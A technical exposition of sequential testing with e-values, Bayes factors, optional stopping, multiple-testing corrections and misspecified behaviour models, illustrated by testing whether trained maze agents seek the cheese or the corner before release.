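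In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two weaker principles. The first is that a summary containing all the data's information about the hypotheses also contains all the evidence. The second is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment actually run matters. Many frequentists (statisticians who judge a method by its long-run error rates) find both plausible, but the likelihood principle rules out p-values. Statisticians still dispute the derivation.

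The posterior can depend on the stopping rule if the prior does. De Heide and Grünwald (2018) point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that some popular *default priors*, which researchers use for their convenient properties, depend on the stopping rule. For example, Jeffreys' prior for a coin of unknown bias changes with the sampling plan. If the plan is to stop after three heads in a row, the prior is *improper*, meaning that its total weight is infinite.

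Even with a fixed number of coin tosses, Jeffreys' prior gives ten times as much weight to biases within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as to biases between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses 100 cents in the second. The bet makes money on average under the prior, but most refused it.

### Rouder's simulation and the reply

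Calibration holds for much the same reason as Wald's error bounds. Every record with a likelihood ratio of 10 is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so the set of all such records is also ten times as probable, whatever stopping rule was used. For example, if a test at the fork stops at a lead of four, it ends with cheese ahead for 96.7 per cent of cheese-seekers and 3.3 per cent of corner-seekers, a ratio of 29.6.

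The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this by simulation in 2014. Under his null hypothesis, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the alternative, he first drew the mean from a standard normal distribution. He simulated 20,000 runs under each hypothesis and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 observations. He then grouped the runs by their final odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. The counts matched the stated odds as closely as they did with a fixed sample of ten, and Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

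De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation and got the same result. They object that Rouder drew the means from the same prior he used to calculate the odds. That makes sense for someone who believes the prior, but few researchers believe a default prior. A common default for the size of an effect is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Applied to a fertilizer's effect on the height of corn in metres, it implies a chance of more than one in twenty that the corn will grow at least six metres taller.

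They therefore fixed the true values. In their example, wheat grows to one metre on average with the old fertilizer and 1.3 metres with the new one, with a variance of 1. When each run had ten observations, the stated odds were somewhat off. When they stopped each run at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the stated odds in runs that stopped early were on average significantly higher than the actual odds.

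Rouder's simpler model shows how this happens. Suppose the true mean under the alternative is 0.3 and the stated odds are exactly 10 to 1 in its favour. The actual odds depend on the length of the run:

| Observations when the stated odds are 10 to 1 | Actual odds if the true mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 25 | 11.8 to 1 |

Three observations can produce odds of 10 to 1 only if their average is extreme. Under the prior, such an average indicates a large effect, but when the real effect is small, the extreme average is mostly luck. An investigator who stops whenever the odds reach 10 to 1 will stop on these lucky short runs.

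In another example, de Heide and Grünwald compared the voting preferences of 100 men and 100 women. Under the null hypothesis, half of each group preferred the Democrats; under the alternative, 45 per cent of the men and 55 per cent of the women did. With a fixed sample, the stated and actual odds roughly agreed, but with optional stopping even the rough linear relationship between them disappeared. They then tried 25 men and 25 women, with 70 per cent support in both groups under the null and 65 and 75 per cent under the alternative. The stated odds were inaccurate even without optional stopping, and worse with it. When they drew the percentages from the prior instead, the odds were calibrated again in both cases.

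The maze investigator has the same problem if competence is unknown. Suppose the prior for a cheese-seeker's rate of taking the cheese exit is uniform between 0.5 and 1, while a corner-seeker's rate is known to be 0.3. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two goals, each averaged over the prior for the agent's rate. After three cheese choices in a row, it is 0.469/0.027 = 17. But a cheese-seeker with a rate of 0.55 is only 6.2 times as likely as a corner-seeker to make those three choices.

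Replying to an earlier critique, Rouder argued that Bayesian statistics should be interpreted on Bayesian terms, without frequentist standards. De Heide and Grünwald agree that this works for researchers who believe their priors, but note that Rouder recommended optional stopping to psychologists in general, many of whom use default priors. They also quote two founders of subjective Bayesianism, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, who warned that people's prior opinions are vague. Even a committed Bayesian can therefore reasonably check what happens at particular values.

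### When a Bayes factor is an e-process

If the null hypothesis is simple, any Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance is a mixture bet, and therefore an e-process. Rejecting the null when the Bayes factor reaches 20 keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below 5 per cent, even if the prior describes real cheese-seekers poorly.

This guarantee usually fails when the null is composite. Hendriksen and colleagues show that the bound then holds only on average over the null's prior. To see how much this matters, suppose the prior spreads a corner-seeker's cheese-exit rate evenly between 0 and 0.5 and a cheese-seeker's evenly between 0.5 and 1. The investigator looks after every episode and rejects the corner goal if the Bayes factor reaches 20 within 20 episodes:

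| Corner-seeker's cheese-exit rate | False rejections |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2% |
| 0.45 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% |

The risk of wrongly rejecting the corner goal averages below 5 per cent because it is low for competent corner-seekers, but it is much higher for clumsy ones. With no limit on the number of episodes, the rule is certain to reject the corner goal eventually for an agent with a rate of exactly 0.5. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, because the corner goal's posterior in this example equals the p-value from a fair-coin test with one extra cheese choice added to the record.

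A different prior on the null can restore the guarantee. The reverse information projection gives such a prior, and at the fork it puts all the null's weight on the agent that picks at random. Chugg and colleagues note that the fastest-growing e-values are often Bayes factors with priors of this kind. The investigator can choose any prior on the alternative, but that choice determines the prior on the null.

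Some composite nulls need no such adjustment because they have a symmetry called *group invariance*. The standard example is a t-test of whether normally distributed data have a mean of zero when their standard deviation σ is unknown. If the investigator gives σ a prior proportional to 1/σ under both hypotheses (the *right Haar prior*), multiplying all the data by a constant leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. The Bayes factor then has the same distribution under the null for every σ, so the same bound on false rejections applies whatever σ is.

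Hendriksen and colleagues prove that this works in general, as long as the stopping rule has the same symmetry. Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 meets this condition, but stopping when the sum of the squared observations reaches 20 doesn't, because that sum depends on the unit of measurement. The result doesn't apply when an agent's competence at a fork is unknown, since de Heide and Grünwald point out that two-way choices with an unknown probability have no such symmetry.

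Unlike a Bayes factor, an e-value doesn't need an alternative that anyone believes. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing a random number generator by compressing its output with a program such as zip. If the output consists of fair coin flips, the program will rarely shorten it, and 2 raised to the number of bits saved is an e-value. Saving ten bits gives an e-value of 1,024. The program implicitly defines an alternative distribution, but nobody thinks that distribution produced the data, so it would be odd to give it a prior and report a posterior. Similarly, an investigator can reject the corner goal with a bet that exploits a pattern in the agent's choices, without claiming to know what the agent is seeking.

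### Can a Bayesian guarantee the conclusion?

Someone who keeps testing p-values indefinitely as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian could similarly design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis.

An investigator with an ordinary prior cannot guarantee a high posterior by sampling until one appears. Before the experiment, the expected value of the posterior equals the prior, so the probability of ever reaching a posterior of t is at most the prior divided by t. If the cheese hypothesis starts at 0.5, the probability of ever reaching 95 per cent is at most 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. At the fork, the actual figure is 0.517, because every cheese-seeker eventually reaches the required lead of four, and so do 3.4 per cent of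 corner-seekers. If the hypothesis starts at 0.1, the limit is 0.105.

The limit applies to agents drawn from the prior, and a prior spread evenly over a range gives no weight to any single value in it. The investigator therefore cannot expect a foregone conclusion, even though a corner-seeker with a rate of exactly 0.5 is certain to be rejected.

The argument also requires *countable additivity*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases add up to the probability that one of them is true. Kadane and colleagues show that without it, a Bayesian may be able to design an experiment with a foregone conclusion. Such a Bayesian might also pay to avoid seeing the results of a free experiment. With a countably additive prior, free information never makes a decision worse on average, so the cost-based rule stops only when episodes cost something.

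### Which question each rule answers

A posterior threshold stops the test based on how likely it is that this agent seeks the cheese, and the cost-based rule stops it when another episode isn't worth running. An e-process bounds how often the procedure would reject the corner goal for an agent that has it.

A Bayesian would say that a decision about a single agent should not be based on how often an e-process wrongly rejects a true goal. Suppose only one in a hundred tested agents is a cheese-seeker, the rest are corner-seekers, and the investigator rejects the corner goal at a lead of four, with no maximum number of episodes. The procedure wrongly rejects the goal for just 3.4 per cent of corner-seekers, yet 77 per cent of its rejections are wrong, because corner-seekers are so much more common. The Bayesian would add that an error rate doesn't help the investigator decide when to stop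 spending money on episodes.

A user of an e-process would question the prior of one in a hundred. Clinics often know how common a disease is, but nobody has comparable data on how common each goal is among trained agents, and the prior on competence is at least as hard to justify. If the prior is wrong, the posterior can be badly wrong with no warning. The person who wants to release the agent may also choose the prior, whereas an e-process protects against false rejection whatever that person believes.

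Because an e-process is valid at every stopping time, the investigator can use an expected-loss calculation with a rough prior to decide when to stop, and the e-process to decide whether to reject the corner goal. A poor prior then makes the test run too long or stop too early, but it doesn't raise the rate of false rejections.

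## Testing many goals or many agents at once

Testing more hypotheses usually creates more chances of a false rejection. An investigator who knows that exactly one goal on a list is true doesn't have to correct for this, because only one null can be falsely rejected. Suppose the investigator runs an e-process against each listed goal and strikes a goal off once its e-process reaches 1/alpha. The remaining goals form a *confidence set* that contains the true goal at all times with probability at least 1 − alpha. The proof takes two lines:

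- The set loses the true goal only if the e-process against that goal reaches 1/alpha.
- By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most alpha.

At the fork with three exits, an agent takes the exit for its goal with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The investigator tests each goal by splitting the initial stake equally between the other two goals. After one corner choice followed by four cheese choices, the e-value is 42 against water, 13.7 against the corner and 0.02 against cheese, so the confidence set contains cheese and the corner. A fifth cheese choice raises the e-value against the corner to 40.7 and leaves only cheese in the set.

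The threshold stays at 20 however long the list is, but if the investigator bets only on listed goals, rejecting a goal takes more evidence as the list grows. With ten goals, each of the nine rivals gets a ninth of the stake, so rejecting a goal takes a likelihood ratio of about 180 in favour of one rival, the same ratio the pairwise test needs. A plug-in bet avoids this increase because it doesn't rely on the list.

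The set can also become empty. Suppose an agent at the two-exit fork takes each exit 25 times in 50 episodes, and the investigator has put half of each coin on the rival goal and half on a rate of 0.5. The e-value is then 39.6 against both goals. Either an event with a probability of at most 5 per cent has occurred, or neither goal is true as modelled. The agent may have a goal that isn't on the list, or may pursue a listed goal in a way the behaviour model doesn't allow. As with elimination, a single remaining goal may also be wrong if the list was incomplete.

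### The goal that predicts best

An investigator with an empty set may still want to know which listed goal predicts the agent's choices best. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, address this kind of question for forecasting models. They give each prediction a loss, such as its squared error, and construct sets that contain all the best models at all times with probability at least 1 − alpha. The method doesn't require any of the models to be true. For example, if an agent takes the cheese exit 60 per cent of the time, the cheese goal's prediction of 0.7 and the corner goal's prediction of 0.3 are both wrong, but the cheese goal is the better model because its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the corner goal.

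When performance varies, "best" can have several meanings, and Arnold and colleagues distinguish three:

- A *strongly superior* model has an expected loss no higher than any rival's at every single step.
- A *uniformly weakly superior* model may do worse at some steps, but its average expected loss up to any point is never higher than a rival's.
- A *weakly superior* model has the lowest average expected loss up to the present, and may lose that position later.

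In one of their simulations, a forecaster is perfect six days a week and slightly off on Sundays. No forecaster is strongly superior in this case, but this one is uniformly weakly superior. A maze agent that seeks the cheese when it is near and the corner otherwise would cause the same problem, because each goal would predict better in some mazes. At least one model is always weakly superior, so the set of weakly superior models is the safest target if the agent's behaviour may change. A model can also return to this set, as some methods did in a study of wind-gust forecasts, whereas a goal removed from the confidence set of goals never returns.

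### When several nulls can be true

Several nulls may be true together if the listed goals overlap. "The agent seeks cheese" and "the agent seeks food" can both allow the agent's actual behaviour if each permits a range of probabilities. Several nulls can also be true if the investigator tests one goal separately in different settings, since an agent might seek the corner in small and medium mazes but not in large ones. The same can happen when testing one goal on many agents or many *checkpoints* (copies of a network saved at different stages of training).

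Suppose an investigator tests the corner goal on each of 50 checkpoints that all seek the corner, and rejects it at a likelihood ratio of 20. Each test has a 3.4 per cent chance of a false rejection, so there are 1.7 false rejections on average. If the checkpoints choose independently, the chance of at least one false rejection is 82 per cent.

*E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) sets out the main ways to measure such errors. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of rejecting at least one true null. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no rejections. The *per-family error rate* is the expected number of false rejections. If all the nulls are true, every rejection is false, so the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal.

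The simplest way to control the familywise rate is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides alpha by the number of tests. The probability of at least one false rejection can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however the tests depend on one another. For 50 checkpoints and an alpha of 0.05, each e-process must reach 50/0.05 = 1,000, which raises the required lead from four to nine. A cheese-seeker gains 0.4 per episode, so it takes 22.5 episodes on average instead of 10:

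| Checkpoints tested | Threshold for each e-process | Required lead | Average episodes with a cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 6 | 15 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 11 | 27.5 |

The number of episodes needed rises slowly because evidence accumulates exponentially, but it is larger in absolute terms when competence is unknown. If a corner-seeker may take the cheese exit up to half the time, the average for 50 checkpoints rises from about 36 episodes to about 84, ignoring overshoot.

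### Averaging and closed testing

The Bonferroni correction treats each e-value separately, while averaging combines them all. If all the nulls in a group are true, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. This holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. An average of 20 or more is therefore enough to reject, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that all the nulls in the group are true. The average is never smaller than the largest e-value divided by the number of tests, which is what the Bonferroni correction uses.

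Multiplying e-values would give much larger numbers, but the product isn't valid under every kind of dependence. If two corner-seeking checkpoints always make the same choice, the product of their ratios after one episode is 5.44 with probability 0.3 and 0.18 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is 1.76.

Rejecting a group of nulls shows only that at least one of them is false. *Closed testing* uses group tests to decide which individual nulls to reject. To reject the null that checkpoint A has the corner goal, the investigator must reject every group that contains it, with each group tested at level alpha. One group consists of all the true nulls, so falsely rejecting any null requires rejecting that group, which happens with probability at most alpha.

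Hartog and Lei (2026) develop closed testing for e-values in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*. They define a null's *adjusted e-value* as the smallest e-value of any group that contains it, and reject the null if the adjusted e-value reaches 1/alpha. As with a single e-value, the investigator may choose alpha after seeing the data, provided the guarantee concerns average losses. When each group's e-value is the average of its members' e-values, the method is called *e-Holm*. Fifty checkpoints form about 10^15 groups, but the investigator doesn't have to check them all. To find the lowest average for a given null, the investigator starts with its e-value and adds the others, smallest first, until the average stops falling.

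### Controlling the share of false rejections

The *e-BH procedure*, which Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced, controls the false discovery rate. With K nulls, the investigator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least:

K / (k × alpha)

The procedure then rejects the k nulls with the largest e-values. For example, suppose five checkpoints have cheese leads of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1. With an alpha of 0.05, the threshold is 100/k:

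| k | E-value | e-BH threshold | Threshold reached? | Adjusted e-value for e-Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2 | 100 | No | 32.7 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 50 | Yes | 32.7 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 33.3 | No | 16.0 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 25 | Yes | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 20 | No | 2.33 |

The largest k whose e-value reaches its threshold is 4, so e-BH rejects the corner goal for the first four checkpoints, even though the first and third e-values are below the thresholds in their own rows. The e-Holm procedure rejects it for the first two, whose adjusted e-values exceed 20. It does not reject it for the third and fourth, because averaging 29.6 with 2.33 gives 16.0, which is below 20. The Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of 100, so it rejects nothing.

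The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate because of its rejection threshold. If it rejects R of the K nulls, each rejected null has an e-value E of at least K/(alpha × R), so 1/R is at most alpha × E/K. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the share of rejections that are false, so that share is at most the sum of alpha × E/K over all the true nulls. Since the e-value of each true null has an expected value of at most 1, the false discovery rate is at most alpha times the proportion of nulls that are true.

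The proof only adds expected values, so it makes no assumption about dependence. This matters for checkpoints from one training run, which are likely to make similar mistakes in the same mazes. Benjamini and Hochberg's original 1995 procedure for p-values can exceed its limit under some kinds of dependence. The standard correction divides alpha by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 4.5 for 50 checkpoints.

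The investigator may also choose some of the checkpoints after seeing their e-values and apply e-BH only to those, provided K remains the number originally tested. If someone tests 50 checkpoints and reports on the ten most promising, the e-value for each rejected hypothesis must still reach 1,000/R.

### When to read the e-values

The e-BH guarantee requires every number in the sorted list to be an e-value. The simplest way to ensure this is to stop all the e-processes at a common stopping time and use their current values. The decision to stop may depend on every checkpoint's results, so each process must be an e-process for someone who sees all the data. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, note that a process built from one record alone may not meet this condition.

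Suppose corner-seeking checkpoints A and B make identical choices in the same maze, and B runs each maze one episode before A. For someone who sees only A's record, A's likelihood ratio is an ordinary e-process. But an investigator who also sees B's record knows A's next choice and can stop just before A takes the corner exit. When the investigator stops this way, A's likelihood ratio averages 2.33, even though A's null hypothesis is true.

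Wang and colleagues show that ordinary e-processes remain valid for someone who sees all the data if the checkpoints' choices, given the current maze, don't depend on anything that happened earlier. The choices within one episode may depend on one another in any way, and the investigator may use past results to choose the next maze. The condition holds when all the checkpoints get the same new maze in each episode and carry nothing over from earlier episodes.

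Stopping all tests at a common time can make it harder to reject nulls. With two checkpoints, e-BH rejects one null if its e-value is at least 40, or both if both e-values are at least 20. Suppose A's e-value is 29.6 and B's is 12.7, so e-BH rejects neither. In the next episode, A takes the corner exit and B takes the cheese exit, and the values swap. Each e-value has now been above 20, but not at the same time, so e-BH still rejects neither.

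Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, note that the processes may have separate stopping times if each process is valid for someone who sees all the data. The investigator could have stopped testing A at 29.6, kept that value and continued with B, and would then have rejected both nulls. The investigator has to decide this before A's next episode, and can't go back afterwards to each process's highest value, because a running maximum can have an infinite expected value and so is not an e-value.

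Tavyrikov and colleagues give an example of the problem in which both nulls are true. For an alpha of 0.05, both processes start at 10 with probability 0.1 and at 0 otherwise. Each step then either halves both processes or doubles one and halves the other, with all three outcomes equally likely. Applying e-BH to the running maxima gave a false discovery rate of about 1.08 times alpha in a million simulated runs. The excess is small, and in another simulation with 200 hypotheses the rate stayed below alpha, but e-BH applied to running maxima no longer guarantees a rate of at most alpha.

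An *adjuster* restores validity by shrinking the running maximum. One such adjuster takes the square root of the maximum and subtracts 1. The result is an e-process that never falls, so more data cannot undo a rejection. But an adjusted value of 20 requires a maximum of 441, which means a lead of eight instead of four. Tavyrikov and colleagues also found an appreciable loss of power in their simulation.

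Familywise control makes past results easier to use. With the Bonferroni correction, an e-process that has ever reached 1,000 justifies a rejection, just as reaching 20 does for a single e-process. Hartog and Lei prove that rejections by closed testing also stand permanently, provided that each group's e-value is an e-process for someone who sees all the data. For e-Holm, the investigator may therefore use the highest value that an adjusted e-value has reached, but must calculate the adjusted e-value from averages of current values, because averaging the separate maxima can break the guarantee.

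### How much sooner the weaker guarantee gives a result

Gauthier and colleagues compared the two kinds of control in their ICML 2026 paper on strategic deviations. Their smaller game has two players with two actions each, which gives four hypotheses. They made two of these false by a small and nearly equal margin. With an alpha of 0.2, familywise control raises an alarm when one e-process reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 20. e-BH does too, but it also raises an alarm when two are at 10 or higher at the same time, so its first alarm can never come later. Over 300 runs, e-BH raised its first alarm 1.15 times as fast on average.

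The advantage was larger in the rock-paper-scissors game with 20 players, which has 60 hypotheses. Over 200 runs, the first alarm took 1,248 rounds on average with e-BH and 2,025 with familywise control. In this game, the e-processes of 15 players grew together. If only one null is false, e-BH usually can't raise an alarm before the Bonferroni threshold is reached either.

Gauthier and colleagues sped up both methods by screening, using the first 50 rounds to choose the ten most promising hypotheses and testing only those on later rounds. The average times, including the screening, fell to 802 rounds for e-BH and 1,438 for familywise control. The screening is valid because the rounds are independent and the test excludes the data used to select the hypotheses. With familywise control, screening saved almost as much time as switching to e-BH, without weakening the guarantee.

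Screening would save episodes mainly on the checkpoints it eliminates. Say the investigator runs 50 checkpoints for five episodes each and keeps the ten with the largest cheese leads. The threshold for these ten is 200, which requires a new lead of seven. A cheese-seeker takes 17.5 episodes on average to reach it. Adding the five screening episodes gives 22.5, the same as without screening, but the other 40 checkpoints need only five episodes each. Screening may also eliminate some cheese-seekers that started badly.

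### One alarm for many streams

Sometimes the investigator only needs to know whether anything is wrong, and can find out where later. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026), the null hypothesis is that a system works as intended on every one of k data streams, such as a medical model's predictions for different types of scan. The paper compares three ways to combine the evidence: the Bonferroni correction, the average and the product. The bound on the Bonferroni test's expected length grows with the logarithm of k/alpha and depends only on the stream with the largest deviation.

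The best way to combine e-values depends on how many nulls are false. If the 50 maze checkpoints choose independently, the product of their e-values is valid. When all of them are cheese-seekers, the product gains 17 nats on average in a round of one episode each, and usually passes 20 after the first round. When one is a cheese-seeker and 49 are corner-seekers, the product loses about 16 nats per round and will almost certainly never reach 20. The average of the e-values works better in this case, because a single e-value of 1,000 brings it to 20.

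Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances the two approaches. Its expected length grows at the same rate as the Bonferroni test's when only a few streams deviate, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/k when many do. Splitting the initial coin equally between the average and the product has a similar effect at the fork. A lone cheese-seeker still needs a lead of nine, while one episode from each of 50 cheese-seekers would trigger a rejection about 99 per cent of the time. The rejection would not identify any particular checkpoint as a cheese-seeker, so it could justify an inspection but not the release of a chosen agent.

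### Which error rate suits a safety decision

Which error rate to control depends on what the investigator will do with a rejection. Suppose the investigator wants to find out when the corner goal disappears during a training run. If e-BH rejects the corner goal for 20 of 50 checkpoints, a false discovery rate of 5 per cent would mean that about one of those rejections is wrong. One wrong rejection would hardly change the overall pattern, while waiting for enough evidence to meet familywise control could hide most of it.

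A single false rejection matters much more if it clears an agent for release. Hartog and Lei point to clinical trials, where researchers test several doses or outcomes and one false positive can endanger patients or lead to the use of an ineffective treatment. An investigator who tests 50 checkpoints and releases whichever one passes has the same problem and should use familywise control. But if the investigator chose the checkpoint for release before seeing any results, a threshold of 20 for that checkpoint is enough, however many others are in the study.

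Including agents that nobody doubted can also make the false discovery rate look reassuringly low. Suppose 45 of the 50 agents are cheese-seekers and the investigator rejects the corner goal for all of them. The e-BH threshold for one more rejection is then 1,000/46 = 21.7, so a lead of four is enough. If the other five are corner-seekers, and the investigator stops testing each one if it reaches that lead, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 16 per cent with independent choices. The false discovery rate is only about 0.4 per cent, because any wrong rejections are a small share of a total that includes 45 correct ones. Someone who wants to release a doubtful agent could therefore add easy cases to the list to make a rejection easier and keep the rate low.

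If each wrongly released agent does separate harm, the more relevant measure is the per-family error rate, which is the expected number of such agents. The Bonferroni correction also limits this rate. With a lead of nine, 50 corner-seekers would produce 0.024 false clearances on average.

When the null hypothesis is that an agent seeks the cheese, a rejection is a warning, and a false warning leads only to an unnecessary inspection. Testing 50 cheese-seekers without correcting for multiple tests would produce 1.7 false warnings on average, which may be acceptable in order to detect corner-seekers after 10 episodes instead of 22.5.

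## What happens to the guarantees when the behaviour model is wrong

When the likelihood ratio for cheese over corner reaches 20, the record is evidence against two claims taken together, that the agent seeks the corner and that a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit at most 30 per cent of the time. If the second claim is false, the investigator can be right to reject the pair and still be wrong about the goal. This is an instance of what philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem, that an experiment can test a hypothesis only together with the assumptions that turn it into a prediction.

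Anytime validity protects an investigator who checks the data often, but it doesn't correct for a wrong behaviour model. The error bound from Ville's inequality depends on the model's action probabilities, so if those are wrong, the stated error rate is wrong too.

### How far the error rate rises

If a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 40 per cent of the time instead of the assumed 30, the e-process falsely rejects its goal with probability (2/3)^4, or about 20 per cent. A test with a fixed number of episodes goes wrong as well:

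| Corner-seeker's real cheese-exit rate | Six or more cheese choices in ten episodes | Cheese lead of four within 10 episodes | Within 20 episodes | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (as assumed) | 4.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.4 | 16.6% | 8.8% | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 22.7% | 38.3% | 100% |

Over the same ten episodes, the fixed test makes more false rejections than the e-process because it rejects at a lead of only two. But the fixed test ends after the tenth episode, while the e-process's chance of a false rejection keeps growing for as long as the investigator continues. Continuing indefinitely is harmless if the behaviour model is correct, but if the model is wrong, it can raise the probability of a false rejection from moderate to one. A maximum number of episodes is therefore a sensible precaution even for a test that doesn't formally need one.

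### The condition that preserves the guarantee

A wrong model doesn't always break the guarantee. Ville's inequality requires only that the expected value of the running ratio M never rises. This still holds if the expected factor in every episode is at most 1 under the agent's real action probabilities, given everything that has happened so far.

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, considers someone who has a forecasting model and a proposed correction to it, perhaps because a laboratory has recalibrated an instrument. They multiply together the likelihood ratios of the corrected forecast to the original one. The real distribution may match neither forecast and may change in response to earlier results. Choi proves that the limit on false confirmations still holds as long as the expected value of each ratio, given the past, never exceeds 1.

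For the ordinary ratio at the fork, with a real cheese-exit rate of p, the condition is:

(7/3) × p + (3/7) × (1 − p) ≤ 1

This holds when p is at most 0.3. The process for unknown competence, with factors of 1.4 and 0.6, has an expected factor of 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92 at a rate of 0.4. Because this is below 1, the process keeps its guarantee for the clumsier corner-seeker, for which the ordinary ratio's guarantee fails.

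Whether the guarantee holds depends on the direction of the model's error, and the size of the error can be misleading. At the fork with three exits, the model assigns a corner-seeker probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of taking the cheese, corner and water exits. Testing the corner goal against the cheese goal gives factors of 3, 1/3 and 1 for those exits. The expected factor is then at most 1 for any agent that takes the corner exit at least three times as often as the cheese exit, however often it takes the water exit. A thirsty corner-seeker with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 behaves very differently from the model, but its expected factor is 0.93 and the guarantee holds. Another corner-seeker, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, is much closer to the model, yet its expected factor is 1.1 and the test falsely rejects its goal 7.2 per cent of the time. Choi shows more generally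 that, for any nontrivial correction, some distributions arbitrarily close to the original model violate the condition that the expected factor is at most 1.

The words "given the past" also matter. Suppose half of all corner-seekers take the cheese exit 10 per cent of the time and the other half take it 50 per cent of the time. The average is 0.3, as assumed, and the expected factor in the first episode is 1. But a cheese choice makes it more likely that the agent belongs to the second half, which raises the probability of another cheese choice to 0.43. With no maximum length, the test rejects the corner goal for every agent in the second half, so the false-rejection rate is 50 per cent.

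Variation between mazes does less damage. The agent that Mini and colleagues examined chose differently depending on its distance from the cheese. If a corner-seeker varies in this way but its probability of choosing the cheese averages 0.3 over randomly drawn mazes, and the investigator draws a new maze at random each time, the probability of a cheese choice given the past is still 0.3, so the guarantee holds. In mazes with the cheese close by, the same corner-seeker might take the cheese exit half the time. If the investigator starts picking those mazes and keeps using factors of 7/3 and 3/7, the guarantee fails.

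The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At a rate of 0.32, the expected factor is 1.04, but the test falsely rejects only 4.9 per cent of the time because the lead has to overshoot the threshold. At a rate of 0.33, the overshoot is no longer enough to compensate, and the test falsely rejects 5.9 per cent of the time.

### Between a valid test and a certain error

Two quantities determine what happens to a true corner goal in the long run: the expected factor and the log drift, which is the expected logarithm of the factor. They give three regimes for independent episodes with a constant rate:

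- If the expected factor is at most 1, the guarantee holds.
- If the expected factor is above 1 but the log drift is negative, the ratio eventually shrinks towards zero, but it may cross the threshold first more often than alpha allows.
- If the log drift is zero or positive, the ratio is certain to cross the threshold sooner or later.

In the middle regime, the ratios of clumsy corner-seekers dwindle to nothing. Choi warns against inferring from such a decline that the test is safe, because a false rejection needs only one crossing. At a rate of 0.4, the log drift at the fork is −0.17 nats per episode, yet a fifth of the records cross, and 70 per cent of those crossings come within the first 20 episodes. Rare large factors can also cause false rejections. In one of Choi's simulations, the forecasts were normally distributed but the data had heavier tails, and single extreme observations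 pushed the evidence over the threshold although it was falling on average.

In this regime, a stricter alpha reduces false rejections less than it should. For independent episodes, there is a θ between 0 and 1 such that the factor raised to the power θ has an expected value of 1. At a rate of 0.4, θ is 0.48. Ville's inequality then applies to M^θ, so the probability that M ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha^0.48. With an alpha of 0.05, the limit on the false rejection rate is 24 per cent, and making alpha ten times stricter lowers that limit only to 8 per cent. To get the real error rate below 5 per cent, the investigator would have to wait for a lead of eight.

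Each choice of factors has its own boundaries between the regimes:

| Factors for cheese and corner | Guarantee holds up to a cheese-exit rate of | Rejection is certain from a rate of | Nats per episode with a cheese-seeker at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 and 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.339 |
| 1.75 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.184 |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.082 |

The growth rate in the last row doesn't by itself show that a test that always bets on 0.7 may never reject the corner goal for a cheese-seeker that takes the cheese exit exactly 60 per cent of the time. Sixty per cent is just below the point where rejection becomes certain. A mixture or plug-in bet avoids this problem.

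Choi deliberately uses the gap between the boundaries. A user can choose the largest tolerable shift and a larger one that would call for action, then test the second against the first. For suitable one-parameter families, the false-alarm limit covers every shift up to the tolerable one. In 5,000 simulated runs of 200 observations, with a tolerable shift of 0.25 and an actionable one of 0.55, the alarm went off in 3.9 per cent of runs at a true shift of 0.25, 27.1 per cent at 0.35 and 83.0 per cent at 0.45. An investigator could set a limit on tolerable clumsiness in the same way, but the test would not reliably separate agents just beyond that limit from those within it.

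### Which goal wins when none is correct

If neither goal on the list describes the agent, the evidence moves towards the one whose predictions are less wrong. Write q for the agent's real action probabilities. For independent episodes, the log ratio of cheese to corner changes on average by:

(divergence from q to the corner goal) − (divergence from q to the cheese goal)

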